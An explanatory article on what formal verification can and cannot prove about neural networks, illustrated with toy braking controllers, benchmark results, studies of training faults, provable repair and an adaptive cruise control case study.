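# Modelling errors and faults in neural networks, and what formal verification can rule out

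## What a verified property says about a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to settle whether a program or circuit meets a stated requirement. Researchers began applying it to neural networks fairly recently. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) surveys 39 methods, the oldest from 2010.

Testing shows how a network behaves on the inputs that were tried, while a proof can cover every input in a set, even an infinite one. That is a strong guarantee, and people reasonably want it for networks that steer aircraft or brake cars. But the proof is only about the network as a mathematical function. A car with a correctly verified network can still fail because its sensor, processor or brakes fail, or because someone chose the wrong property to prove.

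### The network and the property

For a verifier, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a sequence of simpler functions, called layers. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through the layers once, in one direction. A typical layer first computes Wx + b, where x is the layer's input, W is a table of fixed numbers (the weights) and b is a list of fixed numbers (the biases). It then applies an activation function to each resulting number. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit that applies the activation function to one number is called a neuron.

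A training program adjusts the network's weights over many example pairs of inputs and outputs until the network is accurate enough, and after that the weights stay fixed. The architecture and the final weights together determine one exact mathematical function, the *learned function*.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It is an illustration made for this text, not a real controller, and its name from here on is the braking network. Its input is the measured gap d to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and its output is an acceleration a in m/s², where a negative number means braking:

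h1 = ReLU(40 − d)
h2 = ReLU(20 − d)
a = −0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2

At a gap of 50 m, both neurons return zero and the car does not brake. At 30 m, h1 is 10, h2 is still zero, and a is −1. At 5 m, h1 is 35, h2 is 15, and a is −5. Leaving out speed would make this a poor controller but keeps the arithmetic short.

A property of a network f has the form "for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y", where X is the set of inputs the property covers and Y is the set of outputs it allows. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The formal statement of X and Y is the *specification*. A single input in X whose output falls outside Y refutes the property and is called a *counterexample*.

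ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a family of networks that issue turn advice to aircraft to avoid collisions. Its Property 3, as Cordeiro and colleagues summarise it, requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The verifier takes this requirement as a range for each of five input measurements and a constraint on the output. Another common property is robustness, which requires every input within some small distance of a given image to receive the same label as that image.

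For the braking network, X could be all gaps from 0 to 20 m and Y all accelerations of −2 or below. The property is then "a ≤ −2 whenever the gap is at most 20 m". Testing the network at every whole metre from 0 to 20 would check 21 points but none of the values between them.

### A proof by interval bounds

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound a network's values over a whole range of inputs. The verifier passes the range through the network and, at each step, computes a lower and an upper limit that every possible value must lie between.

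- Since d lies in [0, 20], 40 − d lies in [20, 40]. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so h1 lies in [20, 40].
- In the same way 20 − d lies in [0, 20], and so does h2.
- Multiplying by −0.1 turns the limits round: −0.1·h1 lies in [−4, −2] and −0.1·h2 in [−2, 0].
- Adding the lower limits and the upper limits puts a in [−6, −2].

The upper limit is −2, which proves the property for every gap in the range. Both limits are exact in this case, since a is −6 at a gap of 0 and −2 at a gap of 20 m.

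On larger networks, the limits computed by interval arithmetic are often far too wide. The method treats neurons as if they varied independently, although they all depend on the same input, and the lost precision accumulates from layer to layer. A verifier can get tighter limits by splitting the problem into cases and proving the property in each one. It can cut the input set into smaller pieces, or separate the case where a neuron's ReLU passes the number on from the case where it returns zero.

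Suppose the last weight in the braking network is +0.1 instead of −0.1, so that a = −0.1·h1 + 0.1·h2. For every gap from 0 to 20 m, h1 exceeds h2 by exactly 20, so a is exactly −2 and the property is still true. But the interval for −0.1·h1 is [−4, −2] and the interval for 0.1·h2 is [0, 2], which puts a in [−4, 0], and the proof fails. The useless upper limit of 0 comes from combining h1 = 20, which occurs only at a gap of 20 m, with h2 = 20, which occurs only at a gap of 0.

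Splitting the range into [0, 10] and [10, 20] lowers the upper bound to −1 in both halves. With pieces of width w, the bound is −2 + 0.1w, which approaches −2 as the pieces shrink but never reaches it. Using formulas instead of ranges gives exactly −2, because h1 is 40 − d and h2 is 20 − d, so d cancels. The stronger modern verifiers carry linear formulas of this kind through the layers.

### Soundness, completeness and their price

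A verifier is *sound* if it returns "proved" only when the property is true of the object it analyses. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its class. Interval arithmetic is sound because no value can fall outside the limits, but the wrong-sign network shows that it is incomplete. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to prove a property, the property may be false or the limits may just be too wide, so the failure alone is no evidence that anything is wrong with the network.

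For safety the more important of the two is soundness, and most developers who must give something up give up completeness. There are exceptions. SobolBox, an entrant in this year's verification competition, estimates the range of outputs from samples, and its developer openly describes its "proved" verdicts as unsound. (A verifier that is sound on paper can also contain bugs and return a wrong verdict, which is a separate matter.)

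Complete verification can require a great deal of computation. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Meng and colleagues' sample network has four ReLUs and 16 combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

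In practice, most of those combinations never occur. In the proof above, neither ReLU received a negative number, so only one of the four combinations was possible. Branch and bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes as the state of the art, exploits this. The verifier first computes limits that need little computation, then splits the problem only where those limits fail to settle it. However, *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) still describes a trade-off between scalability and completeness in current methods.

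### How large a network a verifier can handle

The best public record of the networks used to test verifiers comes from an annual competition, whose organisers run every team's verifier on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists benchmark networks ranging from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. The largest is VGGNet-16, an image classifier, whose specifications cover changes to as little as a single pixel or as much as all 150,528 input values.

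Those are the sizes of the problems set, which verifiers did not necessarily solve. Six image classifiers in the same competition, all trained with methods meant to make robustness provable, give a better sense of the difficulty. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed that benchmark, gave the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, 10,000 properties per network and 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, about 5%, and on 14.33% of those for the worst network.

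Manino and colleagues say the best tools can verify some properties, including robustness, on networks with more than a million neurons, and they regard anything beyond a few million as a challenge. That seems fair, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The ACAS Xu networks are tiny, yet the original verification runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished; the competition now allows 116 seconds per property. ReluSplitter, a benchmark generator, rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs switch between their two cases within the covered set, which makes the network harder to verify without changing its outputs.

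Architecture matters too. The competition includes vision transformers, which are image networks built on the same design as today's language models, but the α,β-CROWN team had to shrink them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. In the safeNLP benchmark, one of the two tasks is to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a two-layer classifier of about 4,000 parameters reads the list. The verifier analyses only the classifier, so the proof does not cover the language model.

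### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between failures, errors and faults, all of which everyday speech might call "bugs" or "errors". They mostly use the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time until some input activates it.

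Suppose training should have given the wrong-sign network a last weight of −0.1 but gave it +0.1. The wrong sign is the fault. At any gap of 20 m or more, h2 is zero, so the sign makes no difference and the fault is dormant. At 5 m the fault becomes active, and the network returns −2 instead of −5. That wrong acceleration, now in the car's memory, is an error. If the driver brakes in time, the error does not become a failure.

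Suppose the driver does not, and the car is approaching a stationary obstacle 5 m away at 6 m/s. Braking at a constant 2 m/s², the car needs 9 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle, and this collision is the failure. With the correct sign, the car would brake at 5 m/s² or harder throughout and stop within 3.6 m, assuming the brakes respond at once.

The faulty network satisfies the specification. Its output is exactly −2 at every gap up to 20 m, so a sound and complete verifier would return "proved" for "a ≤ −2 whenever the gap is at most 20 m", as it would for the correct network. A more demanding property, such as "a ≤ −4 whenever the gap is at most 10 m", would have distinguished the two. Interval bounds show that the correct network's output stays within [−6, −4] on that range, which proves the property, while every gap in the range is a counterexample for the faulty network.

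Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, and the written description of that purpose can be wrong or incomplete. If a system complies with its specification and still harms its user, the specification has a fault, in this case an omission. They use *verification* for checking a system against given properties and *validation* for checking the specification, and they expect specifications to contain faults, "as does any system". A verifier can't validate a specification because it takes the specification as given.

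### From the intention to the road

It helps to lay out everything between what people want from a network and what happens when they use it.

| Link | In the braking example |
|---|---|
| Intention | The car does not hit what is ahead of it |
| Specification | For every d in [0, 20], a ≤ −2 |
| Learned function | a = −0.1·ReLU(40 − d) − 0.1·ReLU(20 − d) |
| Deployed network | The program in the car that computes a |
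| Hardware | The processor and memory that run the program |
| Surroundings | The gap sensor, the brakes, the road, the vehicle ahead |

A proof normally concerns the learned function and shows that it meets the specification, though strictly the proof applies to an exported copy of the network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that current verifiers read networks in an exchange format called ONNX, so the theorem carries over to the trained network only if the translation is faithful. They also complain that ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation for convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, describes the operator in a single sentence, as taking an input and a filter and computing the output.

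The deployed network also computes with rounded numbers, while most verifiers assume exact ones, and the hardware can corrupt a weight that was correct when installed. The surroundings matter even earlier than the table suggests, because the specification covers the *measured* gap. If the true gap is 15 m but the sensor reports 25 m, the network returns −1.5. This is weaker braking than the specification requires at 15 m, but it does not violate the specification, because 25 lies outside X.

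Researchers can use software verifiers to analyse a network's program code instead of its idealised function. Other tools, such as CORA from the Technical University of Munich, can also analyse a network together with equations for the system it controls, such as a car that must keep a safe distance over a period of time. A proof about the combined system covers more of what people care about, but it holds only as far as the equations describe the car.

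## Training faults and how they differ from software bugs

Faults in real networks rarely resemble the wrong sign in the braking network, an artificial fault that consisted of a single bad weight in a formula short enough to read. In an ordinary program, developers write the instructions that determine the output. A *software bug* is a fault in those instructions, and someone can usually find the faulty line and correct it. For a neural network, developers write only the training program, and training sets the weights. A *training fault* is a fault in the data, labels, architecture, training code or loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) that carries over into the weights.

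*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) describes a post on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by someone whose network for reading handwritten digits was right only 10% of the time, no better than guessing. The likely cause was a typo that made the code rescale the training labels instead of the test data. According to the accepted answer, correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. But editing the code doesn't change the weights a network has already learned from the wrong labels, so the programmer also has to train it again.

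### What goes wrong in practice

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) introduced a scheme that several later studies use to sort such faults. The team manually read 1,059 items involving TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the most popular libraries for building networks. These were 477 Stack Overflow discussions, plus 311 code changes and 271 issue reports and proposed changes from GitHub. Only 149 items concerned a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 mentions of faults, and the team sorted the resulting 375 instances into 92 types under five headings.

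| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The type of network, its layers and activation functions | A developer planned at least four layers in each half of a network and got better results with half as many |
| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type and format of arrays of numbers | A developer used an array with its rows and columns swapped |
| Training | Data, labels, preprocessing, the loss and the training settings | Changing the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) by a factor of 10 to 100 shifted accuracy by up to 10 to 15% |
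| GPU usage | The graphics processors that do most of the computation | The program refers to the wrong processor |
| API | Calls to the library's functions | A necessary call is missing or in the wrong place |

The team then asked 21 other developers which of 15 narrower categories of problem they had encountered. For 13 of the 15, at least half of the developers said they had. Problems with training data were the most common, at 95%, and 78% of the developers who rated them said they took a lot of effort to identify and fix. Missing, redundant or wrong layers were the least common, at 24%. The sample is small and more than half of it came from the team's own contacts, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but training data led by a large margin.

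Not all 92 types matter for verification. When two arrays have incompatible shapes, the program normally stops before there is a trained network to verify. Faults that let training finish are more worrying because they are the most likely to end up in a finished network. They seldom appear in public posts, so counts based on those posts understate them. Humbatova and colleagues found 21 cases of a wrong array shape online and five in interviews. They found no cases of too little training data online but 14 in interviews, and one case of wrong labels online but 12 in interviews. Their explanation is that asking a question on Stack Overflow can't usually solve a training problem.

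### How real the "real" faults are

Researchers who build tools for finding these faults need faulty networks to try them on, and several teams have published collections of supposedly real ones. Jahangirova and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the taxonomy, checked five such collections with 490 faults between them. They had to discard 185, including duplicates, how-to questions and cases where the "faulty" and "fixed" programs were identical. For each of the other 305 they checked four conditions:

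- the faulty code matches the code in the original source (53% of cases)
- the fix matches the one reported there (73%)
- the training data are the same (72%)
- the training data are realistic, rather than, say, random numbers (43%)

Only 47 faults, or 15.4%, met all four conditions. Even the digit-reading typo failed, because its entry in the collection also included changes to two activation functions and the batch size, which the accepted answer never mentioned. In another post, a network for predicting chemical toxicity returned zero whenever the true value was negative, because its last layer used a ReLU, which can't output a negative number. The collection's version of that network was trained on the list of correct answers shown in the post, cut into eight columns, instead of on the poster's data file.

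The team also tried to reproduce 90 of the faults. These included 43 array-shape faults that had failed only the conditions on training data, which make no difference to a shape mismatch. They ran each faulty program and its fixed version 20 times. To count as reproduced, a crash had to occur in every run of the faulty program, and the fixed one had to finish every time. For poor performance, the worst run of the fixed program had to be at least as good as the best run of the faulty one, and the improvement had to pass a statistical test. They reproduced 49 faults, 29 of them from a collection made up entirely of array-shape faults. From the other four collections, they reproduced 20 of 46.

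The original programmers' problems may still have been real. Stack Overflow supplied 84% of the faults, and posts there often leave out the data or part of the code, so whoever compiles a collection has to fill the gaps. But this finding weakens the evidence for the tools. Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software*, report that their tool, FL4Deep, identified data faults with 84% accuracy in a test on 100 faulty scripts. The scripts were 20 Stack Overflow posts taken from two earlier studies, plus altered versions of those 20. Jahangirova and colleagues found that only 2 of 36 faults in one study's collection and 11 of 38 in the other's met all four conditions, so the test is weak evidence of how FL4Deep would perform on a real project. A newer tool, DEFault, presented in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*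 (2025), uses both measurements taken during training and features of the code, and aims to cover all the major categories of fault.

### Where the comparison with software bugs breaks down

For most software, someone can work out the right output for a given input, and a test compares it with the actual output. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers train a network on labelled examples instead. Software testers call the lack of a reference answer the oracle problem. Morovati and colleagues give it as a reason why one common debugging method, which ranks lines of code by how the program behaves in its tests, suits networks badly. The problem also limits formal verification, because people can specify fragments of the behaviour, such as braking at 2 m/s² or harder within 20 m, but not all of it.

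Training faults are also hard to locate. A programmer tracing a bug can ignore every statement that has no effect on the wrong result. In a deep-learning program, as Morovati and colleagues point out, practically every line runs each time, so there is little to ignore, and the weights determine the output. A batch of mislabelled photographs may shift millions of weights slightly without making any one of them wrong by itself. Some testing tools create artificial faults by altering the weights of a finished network, but Humbatova and colleagues found nothing of that kind among their 92 fault types, which suggests that the wrong-sign braking network is an unrealistic fault.

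Even ordinary code bugs are harder to find in deep-learning software. *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (Jahan, Shah and Rahman, 2024) tested four techniques that use a bug report to rank the files most likely to contain the bug. The rankings scored 31 to 34% lower on deep-learning software than on other software. About 40% of the deep-learning bugs had causes outside the project's own code, such as a graphics processor or another library, almost four times the share in other software. Tracing a fault in a trained network is probably harder still, but the study didn't measure that, because it covered bugs in frameworks, tools and libraries.

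A training fault can also go unnoticed because it raises no error. One of the developers whom Humbatova and colleagues interviewed had loaded data with the channels (for a picture, its red, green and blue values) first instead of last. The program ran anyway, and the developer never understood how. Arithmetic works on any numbers as long as the array sizes fit, so a program can train a network on scrambled pictures with no symptom except low accuracy, which might just mean that the task is hard. A verifier will take such a network as input like any other, and whatever it proves about the network will be true despite the fault in training.

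Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Two runs of the same code on the same data therefore produce different networks, and a fault may visibly damage one but not the other. The fault-finding tool DeepFD analyses ten training runs for this reason. A proof about one network does not cover the next, so developers who retrain need a new proof even if the code hasn't changed.

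Finally, a trained network has no line of code to correct. Developers can correct the data or the training code and retrain, which may change every weight, or they can edit the weights directly. Either approach may break something that used to work. Even published fixes do not always work. Of the 29 realistic faults in one collection, Jahangirova and colleagues found nine where the fix made no statistically significant difference and two where it made the network worse.

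### Whether one wrong answer is a fault

In traditional software, a mismatch between the expected and the actual output reveals a fault. Morovati and colleagues argue that a wrong classification by a neural network need not indicate a fault, because a statistical model can't guarantee 100% accuracy. Jahangirova and colleagues say a deep-learning fault exists only if the network is inadequate for its task *and* the root cause is a human error during development or training. If a network misclassifies one smudged digit in 200 and its developers consider that good enough, it has no fault by this definition.

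There is also a good case for treating expected statistical error as a fault. Avižienis and colleagues define faults as the causes of failures, whether or not anyone made a mistake. In practice, a developer who too quickly accepts "expected statistical error" as an explanation may never discover that a whole class of examples was missing from the data.

Most of the disagreement goes away once someone states the requirement. A classifier that must be right on 99% of images can make 100 mistakes in 10,000 and still meet its requirement, so no single mistake shows that anything is wrong. But when a braking network must brake at 2 m/s² or harder at *every* gap up to 20 m, as in the properties that verifiers prove, even one misprediction below that threshold violates the requirement. The verifier does not determine whether a human error led to a counterexample.

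### A counterexample without a cause

Suppose engineers train a slightly larger braking network on recordings of traffic in which no car ever came within 5 m of the one ahead. The first two neurons, h1 and h2, are the same as before, and there are two new ones:

h3 = ReLU(5 − d)
h4 = ReLU(4 − d)
a = −0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2 + 4.2·h3 − 4·h4

At gaps of 5 m or more, h3 and h4 are zero and the output is the same as the original network's. Training changes a weight only if a small change in it would alter the output on some training example. None of the examples has a gap below 5 m, so the weights 4.2 and −4 keep their random starting values. Real starting weights are usually smaller, but these keep the arithmetic simple. Below 5 m, the braking weakens abruptly, from −5 m/s² at 5 m to −1 m/s² at 4 m, and stays there down to a gap of zero.

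The network will get a perfect score on the recordings that the engineers set aside for testing, because those recordings contain no short gaps either. But a verifier given the property "a ≤ −2 whenever the gap is at most 20 m" might return the counterexample d = 3. There h1 is 37, h2 is 17, h3 is 2 and h4 is 1, so a = −3.7 − 1.7 + 8.4 − 4 = −1. Every gap below 4.25 m is a counterexample.

But d = 3 does not show that the recordings stop at 5 m. Mislabelled short gaps or a bug in the data preparation code could have produced exactly the same function. The verifier uses only the weights and the property, so its output would be the same in each case, and someone still has to look through the data to find the cause.

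Verification does not depend on the cause of a fault, so a proof is useful for ruling out the specified symptom whatever its cause. If the verifier had proved the property, the engineers would know that the network never brakes too weakly at these gaps, whether because of missing data, bad labels, a badly chosen loss or something nobody has thought of.

The proof does not rule out any other symptom. Suppose mislabelled recordings lead another network to brake at 3 m/s² when the nearest car is 80 m ahead. The proof covers only gaps from 0 to 20 m, so it can still succeed, and the fault may go unnoticed until the car brakes unexpectedly in front of another driver. A network can also satisfy its entire specification despite having learned a wrong relation between its inputs and the traffic around it.

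### Provable repair

The obvious remedy is to record some of the missing gaps and retrain the network. This addresses the cause but doesn't guarantee that the retrained network will satisfy the property, so the engineers have to run the verifier again. Provable repair instead treats the property as a constraint and computes new weights that are guaranteed to satisfy it.

The simplest version changes only the last layer. The gaps at which neurons switch on or off (4, 5, 20 and 40 m) then stay where they are, and between them the output is a straight line in d. Since a straight line is highest at one of its ends, the output is at most −2 over the whole range from 0 to 20 m exactly when it is at most −2 at 0, 4, 5 and 20 m. This turns a condition on infinitely many gaps into four inequalities. With w1 to w4 for the last-layer weights, they are:

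at 0 m: 40·w1 + 20·w2 + 5·w3 + 4·w4 ≤ −2
at 4 m: 36·w1 + 16·w2 + w3 ≤ −2
at 5 m: 35·w1 + 15·w2 ≤ −2
at 20 m: 20·w1 ≤ −2

The current weights are −0.1, −0.1, 4.2 and −4, and they break the inequalities at 0 and 4 m. Because the inequalities are linear, linear programming can find the solution with the smallest total change in the weights. This solution changes only w1, from −0.1 to about −0.128.

The property now holds, but the result is poor. At 3 m the car brakes at about 2.03 m/s², while the original braking network would have braked at 5.4 m/s². At 30 m, where the braking was already correct, it now brakes at 1.28 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

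Engineers can protect the good behaviour by adding it to the constraints. If they require the output to stay the same at every gap of 5 m or more, w1 and w2 can't change, and the smallest repair lowers w3 from 4.2 to 3.2. A car approaching an obstacle would then brake at 5 m/s² at 5 m, ease off to exactly 2 m/s² at 4 m, and brake harder again, reaching 3 m/s² at 3 m. This is a poor way to brake, but it satisfies the specification, which never required more than 2 m/s².

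Larger networks are harder to repair because the number of straight pieces can become enormous, and because changing an earlier layer moves the points at which later neurons switch, so the constraints are no longer linear. Sometimes no change to the chosen layer can satisfy the property. Rounding can also undo a repair. In the first repair above, storing w1 as −0.127 would break the property again at 4 m. In *Automated Verification and Repair of Quantized Neural Networks*, Song (2024) studies how to repair networks whose weights are stored at low precision.

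Repairing the weights also leaves the training data unchanged. If the engineers never find out that their recordings stop at 5 m, the next network they train on them may have the same fault, and the repaired weights will not correct it.

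## Adaptive cruise control: a proof about a network that learned the wrong model

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at the speed its driver has chosen and slows it down when it gets too close to the vehicle ahead. A neural network can do this job, and a verifier can prove safety properties of the network. But if the network has learned a wrong relation between its inputs and the traffic, the car may still violate those properties on the road. A mismatch between the learned relation and the real one is a *learned-model error*.

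*Erroneous models in neural networks and their threats for formal verification* (Viot, Lussier and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to this problem. According to its abstract, an experiment showed that engineers need good reason to trust what a network has learned before they can use formal verification in critical applications. *New Threat on Formal Verification for Neural Networks* (Viot, Lussier and colleagues, 2022) added an example and a way to tolerate such errors at runtime. Viot also produced a practical example of the problem in an adaptive cruise control experiment, using a simulator and a verification tool. One example shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

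### Reviewing an equation and reviewing a network

Proofs about ordinary control software depend on a model of the world too. The difference, for Viot and colleagues, is that experts can review that model. Take a radar that measures the gap to the vehicle ahead by sending out a pulse and timing the echo:

gap = (speed of light × echo time) / 2

An echo after 100 nanoseconds means a gap of 15 m. An engineer who reads the equation for this conversion can see its assumptions, such as that the echo came from the vehicle ahead and not from a bridge. She can test that assumption and correct the equation before anyone tries to prove anything about the software that uses it.

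Viot and colleagues think this kind of review fails for neural networks. A network that estimates the gap from a camera picture contains no equation involving echo time. Its model of the world is thousands or millions of weights that no engineer chose, and nobody can tell from any one of them what assumptions the network makes about bridges or darkness. Reviewers also have no complete description of the correct function to compare it with.

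This seems right for networks that process pictures but too pessimistic for small controllers. If an ACC network has only three inputs, an expert can plot its output for one speed at a time. A verifier can also check general rules, such as that a larger gap never leads to harder braking. The original braking network satisfies this rule, but the version trained without any gaps below 5 m violates it because its braking weakens just below that distance. Checking the rule would have exposed that fault even if nobody had thought about short gaps.

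### A braking network that receives the wrong gap

Checking the controller more thoroughly doesn't help if the error lies upstream of it. Suppose a second network, the estimator, works out the gap from a camera picture and passes it to the braking network. All of the estimator's training pictures date from the daytime. By day its readings are exact, but at night they are 10 m too long. (The estimator is as artificial as the braking network, and a real one would have less regular errors.)

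Call the true gap s and the estimator's reading d. The verifier has proved:

for every reading d from 0 to 20 m, a ≤ −2

The people in the car need something else:

for every true gap s from 0 to 20 m, a ≤ −2

By day d equals s, so the two statements are equivalent. At night d is s + 10.

| True gap | Reading at night | Acceleration at night (m/s²) | Acceleration by day (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
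| 5 m | 15 m | −3 | −5 |
| 10 m | 20 m | −2 | −4 |
| 15 m | 25 m | −1.5 | −3 |
| 20 m | 30 m | −1 | −2 |

At night, the car brakes more weakly than its occupants need at every true gap above 10 m and up to 20 m. The proof still holds because it covers only readings up to 20 m. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 15 m from a stationary obstacle. By day it stops about 3 m short, assuming the brakes respond at once. At night the network reads the gap as 25 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.7 m/s. The fault is the lack of night pictures, the error is the 25 m reading, and the failure is the collision.

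Viot and colleagues describe a threat to the *use* of proofs, which remains even though the error here was arguably in the property the engineers chose to prove, not in the formal verification. An official who approves the car will probably take "gap" to mean the distance to the car ahead, not a number that another network supplies. The engineers can't simply restate the property in terms of the true gap, because the true gap is not an input to either network.

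### Putting a bound on the estimator's error

The engineers can, however, allow for the estimator's error if they know its maximum size. If the reading never exceeds the true gap by more than 10 m, a true gap of up to 20 m can produce any reading up to 30 m. They would then ask the verifier to prove a ≤ −2 for all readings from 0 to 30 m. It would return a counterexample such as d = 25, revealing the problem before anyone drove the car at night.

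They could make the network start braking 10 m earlier by replacing its present neurons with ReLU(50 − d) and ReLU(30 − d). At night the car would then brake exactly as the original does by day, but by day it would brake too hard, for example at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² at a gap of 30 m. Or they could keep the network and accept a weaker guarantee that it does satisfy, namely a ≤ −1 for every reading up to 30 m.

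Much more ambitious proofs can also include such an allowance. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) presents a method for proving that a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time despite a disturbance within a given bound, with case studies from cars and aircraft. The paper uses the bound to allow for low-precision arithmetic in the controller. Both kinds of proof take the size of the disturbance as given, so someone has to determine it first.

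*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a way to calculate such a bound for a network that estimates a quantity. For each state in a set of possible states of the world, engineers specify the inputs a sensor could deliver and the right answer. The verifier then computes an upper limit on the difference between the network's answer and the right one across all these inputs. For the gap estimator, a state would be a true gap and the lighting, and the inputs would be all the camera pictures possible in that state.

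If the engineers include darkness among the states, a sound verifier can't report a limit below 10 m. The limit may come out close to zero and give them false confidence if they forget darkness, as whoever collected the training pictures did. The engineers therefore still have to think of darkness, but because people write the list of states, an expert can read it and ask why night is missing. This restores part of the review that Viot and colleagues find missing for networks.

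### An ACC network trained on random traffic

In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate the ACC function of production vehicles, treating that function as a black box. Their co-author Armando Tacchella also worked with Viot.

The function's output is an acceleration. The paper counts six inputs but lists five:

- the speed of the car
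- the speed of the vehicle ahead relative to the car
- the distance between them, set to 150 m if the road ahead is clear or the vehicle is further away than that
- the minimum headway, a time gap that the car should keep
- a safety margin in metres, which the function adds to the distance travelled in that time

The missing input is probably the speed the driver chooses. The networks take only the first three inputs because the headway and the margin stay fixed within each data set.

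Demarchi and colleagues had no car simulator, so they drew the three inputs uniformly at random and recorded what the production function returned. The car's speed ranged from 0 to 50 m/s, the relative speed from −50 to 50 m/s and the distance from 0 to 150 m. They made 16 data sets of a million samples each, one for every combination of four headways (1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds) and four margins (2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 m).

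This way of sampling leaves no large hole in the data, such as the missing short gaps that spoiled the four-neuron braking network, but much of the traffic it produces is unrealistic. The speed of the vehicle ahead is the car's speed plus the relative speed. With these ranges, that vehicle is driving backwards in a quarter of the samples and faster than 50 m/s (180 km/h) in another quarter. Training reduced the average squared error over all the samples, so accuracy on these cases counted as much as accuracy in an ordinary queue of cars. A network trained like this could be a good imitation on average and still be poor in the situations that drivers meet.

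### Which properties the networks satisfied

The team tried three architectures, all with ReLU neurons. Net0 has two hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, Net1 has two of 50 and 40, and Net2 has four of 20, 20, 20 and 10. They checked three properties of each:

- *OutBounds*: the acceleration always stays between −3 and 1 m/s², the range of the production function.
- *Near0*: the network never accelerates when the car is too close to the vehicle ahead.
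- *Far0*: the network never brakes when the car is further away than it needs to be.

Near0 and Far0 also have a tolerance, ε. With ε = 20, they do not cover distances within 20 m of the borderline between "too close" and "far enough".

Their verifier, NEVER2, encloses all the values that can reach a layer in a shape with flat sides and passes this shape through the network. It can either split the shape between a ReLU's two cases or draw one larger shape around both, which is usually faster but less precise. The team ran it without any splitting, with splitting for one or two neurons, and with full splitting. Every run took less than a minute. These are the results with full splitting for a headway of 1.5 seconds and a margin of 5 m, and the team says the other data sets gave consistent results:

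| Network | OutBounds, ε = 0 and 20 | Near0 and Far0, ε = 0 | Near0, ε = 20 | Far0, ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net0 | proved | both false | false | proved |
| Net1 | proved | both false | false | false |
| Net2 | proved | both false | proved | false |

Only full splitting was precise enough to prove Near0 for Net2. The faster settings returned "false" even though the property is true.

OutBounds was the only property that all three networks satisfied, and it is a weak one. A network that accelerated at 1 m/s² whatever was in front of it would pass. The failures with ε = 0 aren't very informative either, because Near0 forbids accelerating on the borderline and Far0 forbids braking there. A network that satisfies both must return exactly zero at every point on the borderline, which training on samples will hardly ever achieve.

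The failures with ε = 20 are more worrying. Net0 and Net1 sometimes accelerate when the car is at least 20 m closer than it should be, and no network satisfied both Near0 and Far0. The paper doesn't report by how much the networks broke the properties, and an acceleration of 0.01 m/s² would count as much as one of 1 m/s². It also doesn't report whether the production function satisfies them. If the production function satisfies Near0, the verifier found errors in what the networks learned that a good average score on test samples could easily have hidden.

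The Far0 requirement is itself flawed. An ACC should slow down when the car is going faster than the driver's chosen speed, even on an empty road, but Far0 forbids this. A network that correctly imitates a good ACC could therefore fail Far0.

Another problem is that the printed formulas for Near0 and Far0 multiply the headway by the relative speed, whereas the text multiplies it by the car's own speed to get the safety distance. Suppose the car is doing 30 m/s and is 20 m behind a vehicle doing 20 m/s. According to the text, it should keep 1.5 × 30 + 5 = 50 m away, so it is much too close. The relative speed is −10 m/s, so the printed formulas give a safety distance of 1.5 × (−10) + 5 = −10 m. The car then counts as far enough away, even with the 20 m tolerance, and may not brake under Far0.

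This may be only a misprint, or the team's program may have used the opposite sign for relative speed. The proof of Far0 for Net0 suggests one of these explanations, since a network that imitates a working ACC would surely brake in this situation. But a verifier given the formula as printed and a network that did not brake here could have returned "proved".

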